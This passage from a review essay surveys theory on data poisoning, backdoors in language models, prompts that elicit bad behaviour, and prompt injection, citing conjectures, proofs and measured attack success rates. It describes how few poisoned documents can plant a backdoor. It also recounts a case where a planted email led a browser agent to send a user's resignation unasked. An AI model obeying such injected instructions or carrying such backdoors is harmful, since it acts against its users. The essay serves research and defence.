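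Developers could also protect a model during pretraining by removing harmful text or adding text that shows good conduct. If fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a persona the model already has, a model pretrained on less text about harmful personas, or more about decent ones, should be harder to misalign this way. Draganov and colleagues cite experiments by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues and by Cameron Tice and colleagues in which filtering the pretraining data changed how well aligned the models were. However, removing too much harmful text can backfire. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding by Kenneth Li and colleagues that models pretrained on more toxic text represent toxicity more separately from other features, which should make it easier to suppress later without harming the models' other abilities.

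## What theory says cannot be removed

None of the measures in the previous section makes a model completely insensitive to corrupted text, and some theorists argue that no measure could. People who call this sensitivity intrinsic may mean any of three things:

- *Any learner is sensitive to some degree.* A system that learns from examples can also learn from false ones.
- *Language models are unusually sensitive.* Other learners would change less if they received similar corrupted data.
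- *The present degree is unavoidable.* No change in training or design could make language models much more robust than they are now.

An argument can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to answer a given question correctly, then no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows what clean data look like and can delete examples as well as add them.

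For instance, if a task takes 1,000 examples to learn and the training set has a million, about 1,000 poisoned examples should be enough to defeat any learner. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 examples, just enough to learn the task, contains one poisoned example on average, and about 63 percent of such samples contain at least one.

The three researchers also give a more general reason. The same question can have different right answers in two possible worlds whose data differ in only a share δ of the examples. A learner needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, because a much smaller sample will probably contain none of the examples that differ. But an attacker who changes a share δ of the data can make one world look exactly like the other, so no learner can know which answer is right.

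They proved the conjecture for some simplified tasks, including one they call instance memorisation. It has m questions, each with one of k answers, and the answer to one question reveals nothing about any other, as in a phone book. Each training example is a random question with its answer. A learner that has seen a question repeats the answer, and otherwise has to guess, so after n examples its chance of being right is

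1 − (1 − 1/m)^n × (1 − 1/k).

With 1,000 questions and ten possible answers to each, a learner needs about 2,200 examples to reach 90 percent accuracy. In a training set of 100,000 examples, each question appears about 100 times. An attacker who deletes all 100 examples of one question leaves the learner guessing, with a 10 percent chance of being right. Dividing the training set size, N, by the number of examples needed, n, gives about 45, which is the right order of magnitude for the number of deletions. An attacker who can only add text, as on the web, could add 100 copies of one wrong answer, which would leave the learner no basis for preferring the true one.

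In this task, only the clean examples about a question protect its answer. This supports the suspicion that models are easy to mislead about obscure subjects. If a corpus mentions a village five times, about five false mentions could be enough to mislead a model about it.

The conjecture seems to fail when the clean examples often disagree. Suppose 51 percent of the examples answer a question with "yes" and 49 percent with "no", and the learner has to find the more common answer. Counting the answers in about 4,100 examples identifies the more common one 90 percent of the time, so the conjecture implies that a few hundred poisoned examples in a million would defeat any learner. But a million examples contain about 20,000 more "yes" answers than "no" answers, and an attacker would have to overcome that whole lead. The N/n rule is therefore more plausible for tasks with consistent answers.

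### Splitting the data and voting

If the conjecture is right, an existing defence, Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation, already comes close to the limit. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content, so adding or deleting one example affects only one model and changes at most one vote. If 250 models vote and the winning answer beats the runner-up by 180 votes to 40, an attacker has to change at least 70 votes to overturn the result. The answer is therefore guaranteed to survive any 69 additions or deletions.

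Each model still needs about n examples to be accurate, so a training set of N examples is enough for about N/n useful models. The vote can withstand poison in a fixed fraction of them. This matches the conjectured limit, so if the conjecture is true, no other defence could do better by more than a constant factor. In the yes-or-no example, however, about 240 models with 4,100 examples each would withstand only about 100 poisoned examples, while a single count of all the data would withstand nearly 20,000.

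According to this theory, learners that need less data make stronger defences. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this on image classifiers. Training on altered copies of the images let the classifiers reach similar accuracy with less data, so the researchers could split the data into more parts. This doubled the number of poisoned images that the classifiers' vote was guaranteed to withstand for a dataset of everyday objects, and tripled it for one of traffic signs.

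Learning from few examples may make a single model easier to mislead, but it also lets a developer train many separate models and outvote the corrupted ones.

Souly and colleagues implanted a simple backdoor in language models with 250 poisoned documents. Guaranteeing that this many documents could not change an answer would take a committee of at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's pretraining corpus 501 ways would give each model about 12 billion tokens, roughly the recommended amount for only 600 million parameters. The models would therefore be small and weak, and the developer would have to run all of them for every request.

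Voting is also harder with text, because two good answers rarely match word for word. The models could vote on each token instead, but the guarantee would fail at any token where the vote was close.

### Backdoors and spare capacity

Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents to implant a backdoor even when they used far more clean text. The conjecture instead implies that a training set ten times as large should tolerate ten times as much poisoned data.

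The likely reason suggested earlier, that clean text almost never contains the trigger, could reconcile the two. For a prompt with the trigger, n would then be very large, so N/n would stay close to zero even for a web-sized corpus. This is an interpretation, not a proved result, and it does not explain why the number was about 250.

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a similar result for classifiers that choose between two labels. For example, a spam filter might add up a weight for each feature of an email and mark the email as spam if the total is above zero. If ordinary emails never contain a certain rare symbol, training on them cannot determine the symbol's weight. An attacker can add spam that contains the symbol and is labelled "not spam". If ordinary spam never scores above 5, a weight of −6 for the symbol fits the poisoned examples perfectly and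 leaves every ordinary email's score unchanged.

Manoj and Blum define a learner's memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which it could give arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if this capacity is at least one for inputs carrying the available triggers. A linear classifier with 1,000 independent features, of which ordinary inputs use 900, has a capacity of at least 100, so an attacker could plant 100 backdoors at once. With enough unused features, even a random trigger will work, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the ordinary data look like.

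The number of poisoned examples that is enough does not depend on the amount of clean data. It is roughly proportional to

(V + log(1/d)) / e,

where e is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, d is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V measures the complexity of the classifiers that the learner can choose from. This proves that the success of a backdoor can depend on the poison count rather than the poison rate, at least for learners that fit every training example. However, V would be huge for a language model, and the formula gives a sufficient number rather than the smallest one. It therefore does not explain why so few documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or why the number hardly changed with model size.

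Some learners have no spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor. For example, if a linear classifier's boundary has to pass through a fixed point and ordinary inputs fill the whole input space, any change to the boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs, so a backdoor could not stay hidden. Language models are far from this condition because almost all possible strings of text never appear in training.

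A developer could reduce spare capacity by training a smaller model, but models also use that capacity to memorise useful things. Manoj and Blum cite the "long tail theory", which holds that real data contain many unusual examples and that a model has to memorise them to do well. A language model that can learn the name of a village's river from a few mentions can probably also learn a response to a rare phrase from a few poisoned documents, because the training loss treats both the same way.

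However, the link between rare facts and backdoors is an inference. Manoj and Blum stress that their measure covers only the capacity left over after a model learns the real task, and rare facts are part of that task. In principle, a model could have enough capacity for the facts and none for a backdoor, but nobody has shown how to build such a language model.

They also show that learners can defeat backdoors under strong assumptions. The learner has to know every kind of change that an attacker might use as a trigger, and poison can make up at most about a sixth of the data. Under these conditions, any method that trains a robust classifier from poisoned data can also be used to filter out the poison. If something similar holds for language models, developers cannot avoid the filtering problem with a better training method. That would make the failure of filters against the Phantom Transfer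 attack more worrying.

### Can a prompt always bring out bad behaviour?

A different argument concerns text in the context. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it completely, some prompt can still bring it out. They treat the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture,

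P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. As in the Bayesian account of personas, each sentence that is more probable under P₋ shifts the odds towards it. If a sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β to the log odds on average, the model will behave almost as badly as P₋ after a prompt of

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

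sentences, where ε is the remaining gap on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1.

Because the formula depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad component much rarer helps little. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, four sentences are enough if α is one in a million, and seven if it is one in a trillion. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds only ln(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences.

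Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and put text from the copy into the original model's prompt. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. Their estimate of β was five times as large for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

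The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of a better and a worse part, but the theorem also requires the worse part to behave badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the better part. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a part from a real model, so they used the fine-tuned copy as a stand-in. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes and does not cover methods that control the model while it runs, such as steering its activations.

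For current models, the weakest assumption may be that bad text in the prompt is strong evidence for the bad component. This holds only if the well-behaved component assigns such text a low probability. If a model has learned to expect harmful quotations and provocation from users, that probability would not be low, and β would be close to zero. This would fit the results for Gemini, which reacted very differently to harmful demonstrations and harmful documents, and for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which gave no misaligned answers after either. Those results do not refute the theorem, since a different prompt might still produce bad behaviour.

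*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that an attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a limited amount by rephrasing a request. Under this assumption, there is a high probability that some rephrasing gives a harmful answer, unless the model's outputs are concentrated deep in the safe region. That concentration would require the set of harmful answers to be very small compared with the set of safe ones, which the paper describes as unrealistic. But its threshold for success is very low, because a prompt counts as a jailbreak even if the attacker has to try it many times to get one harmful answer.

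### One false example in the context

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt contained 40 pairs (x, y), where x was a list of 20 numbers and y was a weighted sum of them. The weights differed in every prompt, and the model had to predict y for a new x.

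A transformer with a single layer of simplified attention learns to make roughly this prediction:

average of yᵢ × (xᵢ · x_new).

Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker who replaces one (x, y) pair can make this model give any answer. Suppose the product of the attacker's x and the new x is 1. With 40 pairs, raising the attacker's y by 40 raises the prediction by 1, so raising the prediction by 100 requires raising y by 4,000. The attack still works in a longer context, but the attacker's y has to be more extreme.

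The model is this fragile because it averages the examples without removing outliers. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of linear regression, has the same weakness, but not every method of learning from examples does. One false value can move the average of 40 numbers as far as an attacker likes, but it can barely move their median if the true values lie close together.

Eight-layer transformers similar to GPT-2 were also vulnerable. Changing a single x value was usually enough to bring the prediction close to the attacker's target, while an attacker who could change only y values generally needed to change several.

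The team also tried adversarial training, in which they generated attacks during training and taught the model to answer correctly despite them. Training against attacks that altered three pairs gave substantial protection against attacks that altered seven, especially when the attacks changed x. It reduced accuracy on clean prompts a little for attacks on x and moderately for attacks on y. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to a finished model worked about as well as using it from the start.

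A longer context protected the model against a fixed number of altered pairs but not against a fixed share of them, as one would expect from the Lethal Dose Conjecture. The results differ for backdoors in pretraining, where the number mattered much more than the share, probably because every clean pair in the context is evidence about the right prediction.

Adding layers did not consistently help in these experiments. But *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that deeper models withstood more misleading examples before their answers changed, even when the examples were factually correct. Anwar and colleagues caution that linear regression is a simple task, so adversarial training may work less well for language.

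### Instructions and data in the same text

Prompt injection raises the more practical question of whether a system that receives commands and data as one sequence of tokens can ever be safe. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an answer by David C, one of its technical directors, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

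Current language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data, so David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Ranking instructions and marking untrusted text can only lower the risk, so the article recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

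AI companies have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company trained a model to search for attacks on its browser agent. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks the model had found.

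This kind of work has greatly lowered the measured risk. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was 8.0 percent for the model alone and 1.4 percent with improved safeguards. Anthropic still considered the 1.4 percent rate a meaningful risk. It later improved the model's training again and added more classifiers, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

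The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. No successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and new attacks may work better than the tested ones. Even a very low rate falls short of the guarantee that a database can give.

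### How far the arguments reach

The best-supported claim is that any learner is sensitive to corrupted data to some degree. If true examples would change a learner's answer, identical false examples from an attacker will change it too. Only a learner that ignores its data is immune, and Wang, Levine and Feizi exclude such learners from their conjecture. But the sensitivity can be very small. Halder and colleagues proved that, under smooth conditions, damage grows with the square of the poison rate. Backdoors are not universal, since learners without spare capacity cannot have them.

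None of the proofs compares language models with other learners, so none shows that language models are unusually sensitive. Language models have large spare capacity and receive inputs that no training set could cover, but so do large image classifiers. The comparison with databases supports the claim of unusual sensitivity more directly, but only for prompt injection and only relative to conventional software.

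Theory gives little support to the claim that language models must be as vulnerable as they are now. Wolf and colleagues come closest to supporting it, but their theorem shows only that a harmful prompt exists, and the length of that prompt depends on α and β, which training can change. The falling success rates of prompt injection also count against the claim. For backdoors planted in pretraining, the main obstacle to a defence may be the cost of training hundreds of separate models. If those models voted on an answer and enough of them agreed, 250 poisoned documents would be guaranteed not to change it.
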